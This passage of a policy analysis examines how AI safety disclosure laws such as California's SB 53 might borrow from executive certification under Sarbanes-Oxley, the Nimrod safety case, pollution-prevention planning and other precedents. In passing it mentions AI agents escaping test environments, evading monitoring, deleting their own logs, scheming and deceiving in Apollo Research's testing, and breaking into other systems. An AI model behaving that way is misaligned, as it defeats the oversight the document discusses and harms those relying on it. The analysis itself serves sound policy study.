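| What people count | Citations and injuries | Tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent | No agreed unit; each developer picks its own tests and thresholds |
| Who produces the figures | Inspectors for citations, operators for injuries | Companies, with accredited verifiers in the carbon market | Mostly the developer |
| What they compare it with | Hours of inspection | Sales or production costs | Rarely anything, such as hours of use |
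| Where it applies | A named mine | A site or a company, in Scope 1 or Scope 2 | A model, a special mode of it or a product built on it |

The catastrophes that SB 53 addresses are too rare to serve as a measure. Fatal mine explosions are less rare, but a dangerous mine can still go years without one, so mine inspectors also count violations that make an explosion more likely. The nearest equivalent in AI would be events such as an agent escaping its test environment or a model evading its monitoring.

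Developers already record some of these events, but they have no shared definition of them. This makes a figure like the 80 losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI hard to interpret. A common definition would have to specify, for instance, whether 700 agents that escape together count as one event or 700.

A count of escapes would also need the right denominator. Dividing by the hours that agents ran would help, but, as with car crashes, the developer that monitored most closely would still look worse because it would find more of them. The mine study could divide citations by the hours federal inspectors spent looking for violations, but SB 53 provides for no routine inspections, so it produces no comparable figure.

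## Executive certification and liability for misleading statements

Outsiders can seldom check what a developer publishes about AI safety, because the field has no agreed units of measurement and few inspectors. A law can make lying riskier for the people who know the facts, for example by requiring executive certification, in which a named senior officer signs a statement that a disclosure is accurate. British directors already sign their companies' modern-slavery statements, but they risk little if the statements contain little of substance. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, American executives who knowingly certify false accounts risk prison. Congress passed the act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose leaders denied knowing about them.

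### What the two certificates say

The Act created two certificates that accompany the annual and quarterly reports public companies file with the SEC. Section 302 left the details of the longer one to the SEC, which had until 29 August 2002 to write the rules (Faegre Baker Daniels, 2002). Under those rules, the chief executive and chief financial officer each state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially false or misleading statement. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud. They confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any serious weaknesses in those controls.

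The section 906 certificate is shorter and carries criminal penalties. The two officers certify that the report "fairly presents, in all material respects" the company's condition and results, according to the Federalist Society's *Memorandum Concerning Criminal Penalties of Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Statute*. The U.S. Code sets a maximum of $1 million and 10 years in prison for an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the section's requirements. The maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years if the officer certifies it "willfully", which usually means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. Both offences require knowledge, so an officer who carelessly signs a false report commits neither. However, courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge.

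The Business Crimes Bulletin (2002) noted that section 906 seemed to set no penalty for refusing to certify. Biden (2003), in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763*, responded by putting on the Senate record a Justice Department letter confirming that prosecutors could use existing criminal laws against executives who failed to file the certificate.

A chief executive cannot personally check the accounts of 40 subsidiaries, so many companies use sub-certification, which the Act does not require. Division heads sign internal certificates for their own figures and often ask their managers to do the same. A factory accountant who has to sign may report a problem that would otherwise not have left the factory. But the chief executive can also show the signed certificates to a jury as a defense. Certificates from an AI developer's safety team could likewise bring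 problems to light or help executives defend themselves.

### Did signing make the accounts more honest?

The cleanest test of certification came before most of the Act took effect. In June 2002 the SEC, in a separate order, required the top executives of hundreds of large companies to swear to their recent accounts by mid-August. If investors learned something new from the oath, a company's share price should have moved when its executives swore it or failed to. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues found no significant reaction in either case. Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied only large banks, whose accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to read, and found that their share prices rose when executives certified.

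The null result does not prove the oath was useless. Investors may already have worked out which companies to trust, or executives may have corrected their accounts before swearing to them. Share prices also reflect only what investors learned, not whether later reports improved.

Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that after 2002, companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but changed their actual operations more to reach profit targets, for example by cutting research spending. An executive can truthfully certify profits raised this way, because the company really did spend less.

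Even the fall in accounting manipulation is hard to attribute to the signatures, because the same Act created a regulator for auditors, made companies assess their internal controls and required outside auditors to examine those controls at larger companies. The collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also frightened other auditors. Researchers can estimate the effect of the control audits by comparing larger companies with the exempt smaller ones. But executives at smaller companies also had to sign, and no comparable group had all the other reforms without the signature requirement.

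Psychological research offers little help in judging whether certification makes executives more honest. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people were more honest when they signed a form before filling it in rather than after. The same researchers later failed to replicate the result, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 because of fabricated data.

### Proving what the signer knew

Richard Scrushy, who ran the American healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under the Act. The prosecution's case looked strong because five former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty in the company's accounting fraud and one had secretly recorded Scrushy for the FBI. Scrushy's lawyers argued that these men had run the fraud themselves, hidden it from him, and blamed him to get lighter sentences. In June 2005 an Alabama jury acquitted him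 of every charge before it.

The certificate proved that Scrushy had vouched for the accounts, but prosecutors still had to prove that he knew they were false. Juries do not always believe executives who say they did not know. Three months earlier, another jury had convicted WorldCom's Bernard Ebbers, who made the same claim. Civil suits have a lower standard of proof, requiring only that a claim be more likely true than not. In 2009 the judge in a shareholders' civil suit found Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay billions of dollars. Most proposals for AI rely on civil penalties, which makes knowledge easier to prove but puts nobody at risk of prison.

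### How liability changes the wording

A company that fears a lawsuit can check its statements more carefully, or it can say less. Suppose a developer's monitoring system caught 94 of 100 staged escape attempts. The developer can publish that figure, which someone could disprove with a leaked log, or it can write that its monitoring is "robust". American courts often dismiss investors' claims over words like "robust" because they treat such words as puffery, praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The figure is far more useful to readers, but a lawyer reviewing the draft has good reason to delete it. California is suing OpenAI under consumer law over its claims of robust monitoring, and the case may show whether companies can safely use such words outside securities cases.

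Saying nothing carries even less legal risk. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot use the SEC's main rule against misleading statements to sue over a pure omission. They must point to a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. A disclosure mandate limits a company's ability to stay silent by listing subjects it must cover.

To protect candid forecasts, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives public companies a safe harbour from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as sales forecasts. The company must label the statement as forward-looking and add "meaningful" warnings that name important factors that could make it wrong, so a general warning such as "actual results may differ" is not enough. If the warnings are inadequate, investors must still prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false to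 win. The safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings or cases brought by the government.

Anthropic's prospectus for its initial public offering, quoted in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, warns that autonomous capabilities "could increase the potential for harm" through errors, misalignment or security exploits. Almost any company that sells AI agents could print that sentence, which shows how easily such warnings become boilerplate. The word "could" is also risky, because courts have found warnings misleading when a company presented a danger as hypothetical after it had already happened. A developer whose agents have broken into other companies' systems should say so beside the warning.

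Research on whether lawsuits improve risk warnings is mixed. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard found that when the warnings were voluntary but could earn a company the safe harbour, companies more likely to face lawsuits listed more risks, updated the wording more each year and wrote more readably. The gap narrowed after the SEC made the warnings mandatory in 2005, because the other companies improved. But Richard Cazier and colleagues found that judges and SEC staff were less likely to criticise risk sections that were long and full of boilerplate, which gives companies a reason to make them longer.

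### When is a safety statement false?

American authorities have already acted against false claims about AI products. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. A year later, federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI was completing purchases that workers in the Philippines were making by hand. The Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay for selling a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. In another case, it said that Workado had claimed high accuracy for a tool for detecting AI-written text that was barely better than a coin toss.

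Investigators in these cases could compare the claim with existing software, workers or test results. A statement that a model poses little catastrophic risk is harder to judge, because whether a catastrophe happens does not prove whether the statement was careful or reckless.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar difficulty in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about opinions in documents used to sell securities. Roughly, an opinion can mislead if the speaker does not hold it, if it contains a false statement of fact, or if it omits facts about its basis that a reasonable reader would expect. A comparable opinion from an AI developer would be, "We believe this model cannot meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon."

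- If its safety team had told the executives that the model could help, they probably did not believe the statement.
- If the developer ran no relevant tests, the statement misleads by implying a basis that does not exist.
- If two tests were reassuring, one was alarming and the developer mentioned only the first two, the statement is a half-truth.
- If all the evidence was reassuring and the developer described it fairly, the statement was not misleading, even if someone later uses the model to make a weapon.

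SB 53 bans misleading statements but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The California State Assembly listed this exemption among the late amendments that narrowed the bill. It is one of the easier amendments to defend, because a developer that could be fined for an honest mistake would have a strong reason not to publish any estimate.

Vague quantities remain a problem. If a developer's staff put the chance of a serious escape at 5% a year and the developer calls the risk "low", nobody can say whether the word is false. Publishing the 5% figure would let readers dispute it and let an insider compare it with the internal estimate.

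### Facts, process and conclusions

An officer could certify several different things about a safety document, and the choice largely determines what the signature is worth.

| What the officer certifies | Example | What could prove it false | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | "We ran these 14 tests on the released version, and this report gives every result" | Test logs | Whether they were the right tests |
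| Process | "We followed our framework, and the safety committee approved the release" | Minutes, emails and access records | Whether the framework is any good |
| Conclusion | "The remaining catastrophic risk is acceptable" | Evidence that the officer did not believe it, or hid contrary findings | Whether an honest officer was simply wrong |

The conclusion that a system's risk is acceptable matters most to the public, but it is the least suitable for an executive to certify. Sarbanes-Oxley requires executives to certify that the accounts present the company fairly, but much of what "fairly" means comes from detailed accounting standards. AI developers have no equivalent standards for acceptable risk. An officer who had to certify that the risk was acceptable would probably define "acceptable" loosely or ask the safety team for a lower estimate.

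It would be more sensible for the officer to certify the facts and process, and to publish the conclusion as an opinion, with its reasons and any serious internal disagreement. The officer could also certify that the report omits no result that staff considered important. An engineer who knew of such an omission could then contradict the officer directly.

### Employees as evidence of knowledge

Evidence of what executives knew usually has to come from someone inside the company. Duball relays a *New York Times* report that staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security months before the Hugging Face attack and the company had ignored them. The newspaper had seen company emails. Such records would be important evidence if an officer had certified the company's safeguards during those months.

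SB 53 creates a paper trail of this kind. The legal research institute LawAI explains in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that a large developer must run an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and brief its board on the reports every quarter. A director who attended those briefings could not easily claim ignorance, as Scrushy did. The law also protects any employee who tells the authorities about a suspected violation, including a misleading statement about the company's framework. LawAI says this lets employees correct such statements for the first time, though only to officials.

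Protection is narrower for an employee who sees a danger that involves no violation of law. It covers only staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. LawAI warns that employees may stay silent because they cannot tell whether they or their concern would qualify. For example, they would have to judge whether a novel flaw could kill more than 50 people in a single incident.

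Late amendments to SB 53 removed whistleblower protection for contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, San Francisco Public Press, 2025) reports that early drafts also covered board members, and that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Developers hire many contractors to attack models and evaluate their safety, so they may be the first to know that a published result is wrong. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* suggests that a good lawyer could argue the law covers some contractors, but few people would want to risk their income on that argument. The article largely welcomes the law but objects that it relies on employees to report catastrophic risks that the company itself should have to report.

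The penalty for retaliation is also small. The state can fine a company $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. LawAI thinks a lawsuit by the whistleblower could be a stronger deterrent because it could lead to damages. But Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts long disputes over what a whistleblower can recover, because the law does not provide for compensatory or punitive damages.

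### Who would sign under the current proposals

An early draft of SB 1047 in the California Legislature would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury. Opponents said this could send developers to prison, and legislators later removed the perjury penalty. A later version of the bill added annual audits by an outside firm. SB 1047 was vetoed, and the law that replaced it, SB 53, requires neither a certificate nor an audit.

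Anthropic has proposed a milder certificate. Its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require developers to name a responsible officer and publicly certify that they had followed their safety framework. It would also give them a 30-day right to cure, which could let a developer escape a penalty by correcting a violation after being caught. In a June proposal, Anthropic (2026) left out the right to cure. Developers would certify compliance to a government agency each year and face civil penalties for material misrepresentation. The company would still make the certification, and the proposal does not require the named officer to sign it or pay anything if it is false.

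The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) pays more attention to the risk of discouraging candour. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that developers name an officer responsible for their framework and file quarterly reports with the government on how far AI has automated their research. Knowingly false statements in those reports would bring penalties. Developers that found and corrected their own errors in good faith would be protected, and no developer would be penalised for a truthful disclosure alone. This gives companies less reason to hide bad results. But a regulator would still need to act on the dangers revealed in truthful reports, because otherwise a developer could disclose a serious problem every quarter without fixing it.

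The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, would instead require certifications from people outside the company. Auditors would check each year whether a large developer had followed its framework, and the lead auditor would certify the results. For the very largest developers, a licensed verification organisation would also judge whether the safeguards were adequate, and its lead partner would certify that the report was accurate and omitted nothing material. The bill's transparency and verification provisions do not require an officer of the developer to sign such a certification.

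The bill would also make some false statements harder to punish than they are under SB 53. Its ban on inaccurate statements in a model's transparency report applies only if the developer made them "knowingly", so an enforcer would have to prove what the developer knew, which was the difficulty in the Scrushy trial. The licensed verifiers who sign would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity might persuade firms to enter a new and risky business. ARI accepts limited protection while government examiners do the same work, but argues that verifiers should not have it once others depend on their findings.

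*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, goes further than any of these by proposing personal certification together with independent audits, internal controls and an oversight body. This is closer to what Congress passed in 2002, and the evidence from that period gives little reason to expect certification to work without the other measures. Sanders (2026) wants to prosecute AI chief executives when their products break the law, which would punish the conduct itself, whatever the company had written about it.

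As introduced in February, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would instead protect a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The securities safe harbour at least requires meaningful warnings. If courts accepted any published protocol, a careless developer could use a vague one as a defence against its victims' claims. Anthropic and ARI both say that compliance with a federal law should not give developers immunity.

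The most serious objection to certificates of compliance is that developers write their own frameworks, so an officer can truthfully certify that the company followed one that promised almost nothing. In a September letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), a coalition argued that transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. ARI's plan would set minimum standards for frameworks, including thresholds expressed as model behaviour or test results, so that a company could not strip its framework of meaningful commitments before an officer certified compliance.

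So far, American chief executives have signed much weaker, voluntary safety standards. The heads of leading AI companies and President Trump signed them in late September, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. The White House announced no way to enforce them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. They only "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the January date, and the auditors' work has no deadline. There is no specific penalty for breaking these promises, but a company that falsely announces it has kept them could still face a case under the laws that regulators used against Delphia and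 DoNotPay.

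## Whether compelled safety documents improve decisions inside organisations

Like the internal certificates that managers sign for a chief executive, safety documents could bring problems to light even if outsiders learn nothing from them. Whoever prepared a developer's bland published framework may have found a hazard, got a named manager to take charge of a safeguard, or won the safety team a place at the meeting where executives approve a release. None of this would show in the published text. Defenders of weak disclosure laws can always make this claim, and outsiders can seldom check it.

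Dated internal records would help show whether a safety document influenced a decision. Suppose a draft report of 3 May notes that an AI agent can delete its own logs, an engineer fixes this on 6 May, and executives approve the release on 10 May. The draft probably contributed to the fix, especially if nobody had raised the problem before. If the executives had approved the release on 2 May, the draft could not have influenced their decision. Even the first sequence doesn't show that the law led to the fix, because a careful company might have written the draft anyway. To test the law's effect, researchers have to compare organisations that had to prepare a document with similar ones that did not.

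### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, which was supposed to identify this kind of danger.

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The people preparing one might claim that a fuel leak will not start a fire, give their reasons, and cite the test results or maintenance records behind each reason. Operators therefore have to identify the dangers in their own systems instead of just following a list of rules. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people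 in 1988, and regulations extended the requirement to military aircraft in 2002. The safety case for the Nimrod, one of these aircraft, was an internal document, so it is a direct test of whether requiring organisations to prepare safety cases improves their decisions.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry into the loss of the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the safety case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. According to passages of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work took almost four years and cost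 more than £400,000.

BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, which was both, was the risk of fire from a duct that carried very hot air through a bay where fuel could collect. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not reveal how many hazards remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team had not read them carefully and later classed the fire risk as "tolerable".

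The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists specific errors in the safety case.

| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it in flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation covered the duct | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
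| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | By 2006 the operational aircraft had about one such leak a fortnight |

People who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected most of these errors. But nobody at the fleet's home base helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed, as Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The full version was accessible from only one terminal, at a BAE site.

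Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and reached the bay, where the duct ignited it. Earlier flights had shown that escaped fuel could run back along the outside of the aircraft and get in again.

He traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe they already know the answer tend to treat an open hazard as unfinished paperwork. The flying record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because much of it came from a Nimrod that differed from the one flying in 2006. Engineers had extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and fitted permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, and by 2006 the aircraft were old and in heavy use.

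Haddon-Cave had the benefit of hindsight in judging that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss, but preventing it would not have taken unusual foresight. H73 was already on the list, and the people responsible only had to investigate it properly. The document may even have made things worse, since anyone who believed the bay had a fire suppression system had less reason to worry about a fire there.

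He still called safety cases invaluable and wanted the military to keep them. He proposed shorter ones, written in-house with help from crews and maintainers, and renamed "risk cases" so that their authors would not start by assuming safety.

The safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan see similar problems well beyond military aviation. They distinguish safety work, meaning activity intended to improve safety, from the safety of work, meaning whether people get hurt. With colleagues, they use the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and meetings that are done in the name of safety but don't make operations safer. Clutter accumulates because managers can easily add a form after an accident but look reckless if they remove one. This argument is mainly conceptual and doesn't measure how much safety paperwork is useless.

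The effect of compelled safety documents on decisions inside organisations is hard to measure when disasters are rare, according to a National Academies report described in the Environmental Resource Center's *Safety Regulations for High Hazard Industries* (2017). Pollution allows a better test because factories release measurable amounts of it every year.

### Plans that cut pollution

Several American states require factories to plan how to prevent pollution. A plant has to review its production processes, look for ways to use or release fewer toxic chemicals, and set goals. In some states, including Massachusetts, the detailed plan stays at the plant and the owner does not have to carry it out. Any effect in those states must come largely from the planning itself or the accompanying contact with regulators.

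Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared changes at about 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants required to make pollution-prevention plans cut their toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to adopt source reduction, which means creating less waste in the first place. According to later reviews, the advantage faded after several years, perhaps because plants had already found the cheap improvements when they made their first plans.

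Another study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, linked state pollution-prevention programmes to a fall of about 12% in average releases. The fall was 24% in states that adopted programmes early and 5% in late adopters. Technical assistance and outreach worked best, so some of the benefit probably came from experts who could tell plant managers what to change.

There is also a plausible way for planning to reduce pollution. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention* found that the average source-reduction project cut releases of the targeted chemicals by 9–16% in its first year. Changing raw materials had a large effect, but better inventory control had no detectable effect. A plan full of inventory controls might therefore look substantial without reducing pollution.

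This evidence still has two weaknesses. Plants report their own releases, so a new programme can change their reporting as well as their pollution. States that pass planning laws may also put pressure on factories in other ways. Still, this is the best evidence that compulsory planning can change what an organisation does, and it is far stronger than any available for AI.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) argues that requiring companies to plan can work well when the companies differ greatly and regulators find their results hard to monitor. Both conditions hold for AI developers, but without agreed units of measurement, a regulator would also struggle to tell whether a plan had achieved anything.

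### How impact statements changed projects

*Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) compares planning duties on companies to those that the National Environmental Policy Act placed on American federal agencies. Under the act, which dates from 1970, an agency must study the environmental effects of a major project, and the alternatives to it, before deciding, but it doesn't have to choose the least harmful option.

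In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor studied how the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service responded to the duty to write environmental impact statements. He described how the duty brought environmental specialists into the agencies and gave them some influence over projects. Much of that influence depended on outsiders who could read the statement, object and sue. An engineer who ignored the agency's own biologist risked facing the same argument in court.

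The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen later pointed out that agencies often change a project to avoid writing a full environmental impact statement. If a road would damage a wetland, for example, the agency may promise to restore another one and then conclude that the overall harm is too small to require a full statement. The public then gets a shorter document about a less harmful project. A study that measured the law's success by the length or detail of its documents would count this as a failure. But agencies often don't check afterwards whether the promised measures worked, so the harm may not have been reduced.

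Officials have sometimes credited the process with improving their decisions. In 1992 the energy secretary, James Watkins, told Congress he was grateful for the act because it had kept him from being pushed into choosing the wrong technology for producing tritium, a material used in nuclear weapons. This is one official's account of his own decision, and the delay caused by the process may have helped more than the analysis, since the end of the Cold War was reducing the need for tritium.

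### Two accounts of privacy work

Companies that handle personal data also have to assess risks and keep records, and researchers disagree about how this affects the companies internally. In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders. They found executives with real influence over company strategy, although American privacy law looked weak and incomplete on paper.

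Mulligan and Bamberger later extended the work to almost 100 interviews in five countries. *The Modern Privacy Function* reports that privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States, whose laws are very different. According to a summary of their book, *Privacy on the Ground*, these two countries had more ambiguous regulation and the strongest privacy management. Companies in France and Spain, which had more detailed rules, leaned towards compliance processes.

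One possible reason is that a company needs an expert to interpret an unclear duty, while a clerk can handle a detailed form. AI laws that specify exactly what a report must contain would help outside readers, but they might also lead safety teams to fill in forms instead of exercising judgement. Five countries are too few to establish this, though, and Germany and the United States differ from France and Spain in many other ways.

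The legal scholar Ari Waldman interviewed engineers, designers and lawyers at technology companies for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) and the later book *Industry Unbound*. Many of the engineers had little contact with the privacy office and thought of privacy narrowly, as notices or encryption. Waldman argues that companies often reduce privacy impact assessments to forms that staff complete to show compliance, and he connects this to Edelman's work on symbolic structures.

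Both accounts may be accurate, since a privacy officer can advise the board while an engineer at the same company just ticks boxes. The leading officers were also describing their own importance, and their companies were probably better than average. Waldman's interviews are the better guide to whether assessments change products, because he spoke to people who built the products, but they can't show how common the problem is.

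### What documentation does for AI engineers

AI researchers have explicitly claimed that writing documentation can help the people who write it. A datasheet answers standard questions about a dataset, such as why its creators made it and how they collected the data. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), one goal is that creating a datasheet will help its authors anticipate ethical issues.

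In a 2021 experiment, Karen Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud as they solved a problem using a deliberately troubling dataset. Eleven of them also had a datasheet for it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The experiment suggests that good documentation helps the engineers who use it, but someone else had written the datasheet, so it didn't test whether writing one helps the writer.

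Amy Heger and colleagues came closer to that question in 2022, when they interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company and had them answer datasheet questions. The practitioners did not connect the questions with responsible AI, even though prompting ethical reflection was one of the questions' main purposes. They also wanted software to fill in as much of the documentation as possible, which would save time but remove any benefit that comes from thinking about the questions.

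Both studies are small, and neither followed a product to release. To test whether its forms work, a company could randomly assign some teams to complete them early, then compare how many design changes those teams and the others made. There seems to be no published trial of this kind at a frontier developer.

No public case seems to show that drafting a legally required AI safety report delayed or altered a release. The closest cases come from voluntary testing. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that the safety group Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version because it deceived and schemed too often. Anthropic released a later version and said it had largely fixed the underlying fault. It also added stronger safeguards for the release because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. These findings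 changed what Anthropic released, but they came from tests the company might have run even without a report to write.

### When the work can still change the decision

A safety document is most likely to influence a design if work on it starts early. According to the safety engineer Tim Kelly, engineers who write a safety case after finishing a design may discover a fault that only an expensive redesign could fix. They then write what he calls an "apologetic" safety case, which explains why the known fault is acceptable. *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (2021) similarly argues that considering ethical problems before building an AI system, and possibly deciding not to build it, matters more than documenting the system afterwards.

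SB 53 only partly secures early preparation, because the transparency report is due at release, when a developer may already have spent months on training and promised the model to customers. Canada's visa-triage assessment came even later, years after the pilot. A legislature that wanted earlier preparation could require a first assessment before the main training run, though the developer would then know less about what the model could do.

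People who write safety documents also need enough authority to act on what they find. The Nimrod project team gave the management of its safety case to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision. Someone in that position might notice that 40% of the hazards are open but would struggle to get a fleet grounded. The equivalent in an AI company would be a policy writer who collects test results from engineers and has no say over the release date. An author who can refuse to sign until someone closes a hazard has a much better chance of changing the product.

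Authority doesn't guarantee good judgement, so someone outside the team has to challenge the argument. The Military Aviation Authority warns that organisations usually recognise the skill needed to write a safety case but overlook the skill needed to criticise one. QinetiQ was supposed to provide that criticism for the Nimrod, but it couldn't do so usefully because it didn't read the reports. Auditors who do read the reports can still treat the audit as the ritual that Power described. Haddon-Cave quotes a witness at the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash who complained that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The Office for Nuclear Regulation now includes the shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case in its guide for British nuclear inspectors.

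American courts have long reviewed whether environmental impact statements cover enough. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer much more to agencies on that question. Agencies may now write shorter and more useful documents because they are less afraid of being sued over a missing detail. They may also listen less to their own specialists, whose influence came partly from the threat of a lawsuit. Researchers could test for both effects by comparing projects from before and after the ruling.

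### Does publication make people less candid?

If staff expect outsiders to read what they write, they may leave out their doubts. An engineer who thinks a safeguard has a one-in-five chance of failing might write that it "could benefit from further work". Both the published document and the internal discussion behind it would then be vague, so a disclosure mandate could worsen the deliberation it is meant to improve.

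The best test of how disclosure affects internal deliberation comes from the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates. Staff had recorded its meetings for years, but most members didn't know that transcripts survived. In 1993 the Federal Reserve revealed that the transcripts existed and agreed to publish them after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat also found more conformity, especially among less experienced members, but found that those members came better prepared. Hansen, McMahon and Prat judged that the gain from preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity.

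The studies suggest that the fear about candour is justified, but also that publication can make people prepare more thoroughly. They concern interest-rate policy rather than safety engineering, and a five-year delay protects speakers more than publication on release day would. The net effect for AI safety reports could be good or bad.

Keeping safety documents secret doesn't guarantee candour either. The public could not read the Nimrod safety case, yet BAE still hid the number of open hazards from its own customer. BAE had a commercial reason to make the work look finished, whether or not the safety case was published.

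Courts can also obtain documents that are kept from the public. California has already subpoenaed OpenAI over its security failures, and lawyers who have seen this may advise staff to discuss problems by phone instead of in writing. American courts have been reluctant to recognise a general privilege for companies' self-criticism. In 2005, Congress created a narrower one for hospitals that lets staff report errors to specialist safety organisations with some protection from lawsuits. The underlying medical records remain available as evidence, so a hospital cannot hide what happened to a patient by reporting it. An AI law could similarly protect an engineer's analysis of a failure while leaving the system's logs open to investigators.

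Legislators can also separate the working document from the public one. Engineers could record their doubts in an internal version, an outside reviewer could read it in full, as METR has done at Anthropic, and the public could get the conclusions. The public version could become a polished summary like the one BAE presented at its handover meetings. Legislators would limit this risk by requiring it to state a few facts, such as how many hazards were open when executives approved the release and who accepted each one. Those facts need not reveal who raised a doubt or how strongly.
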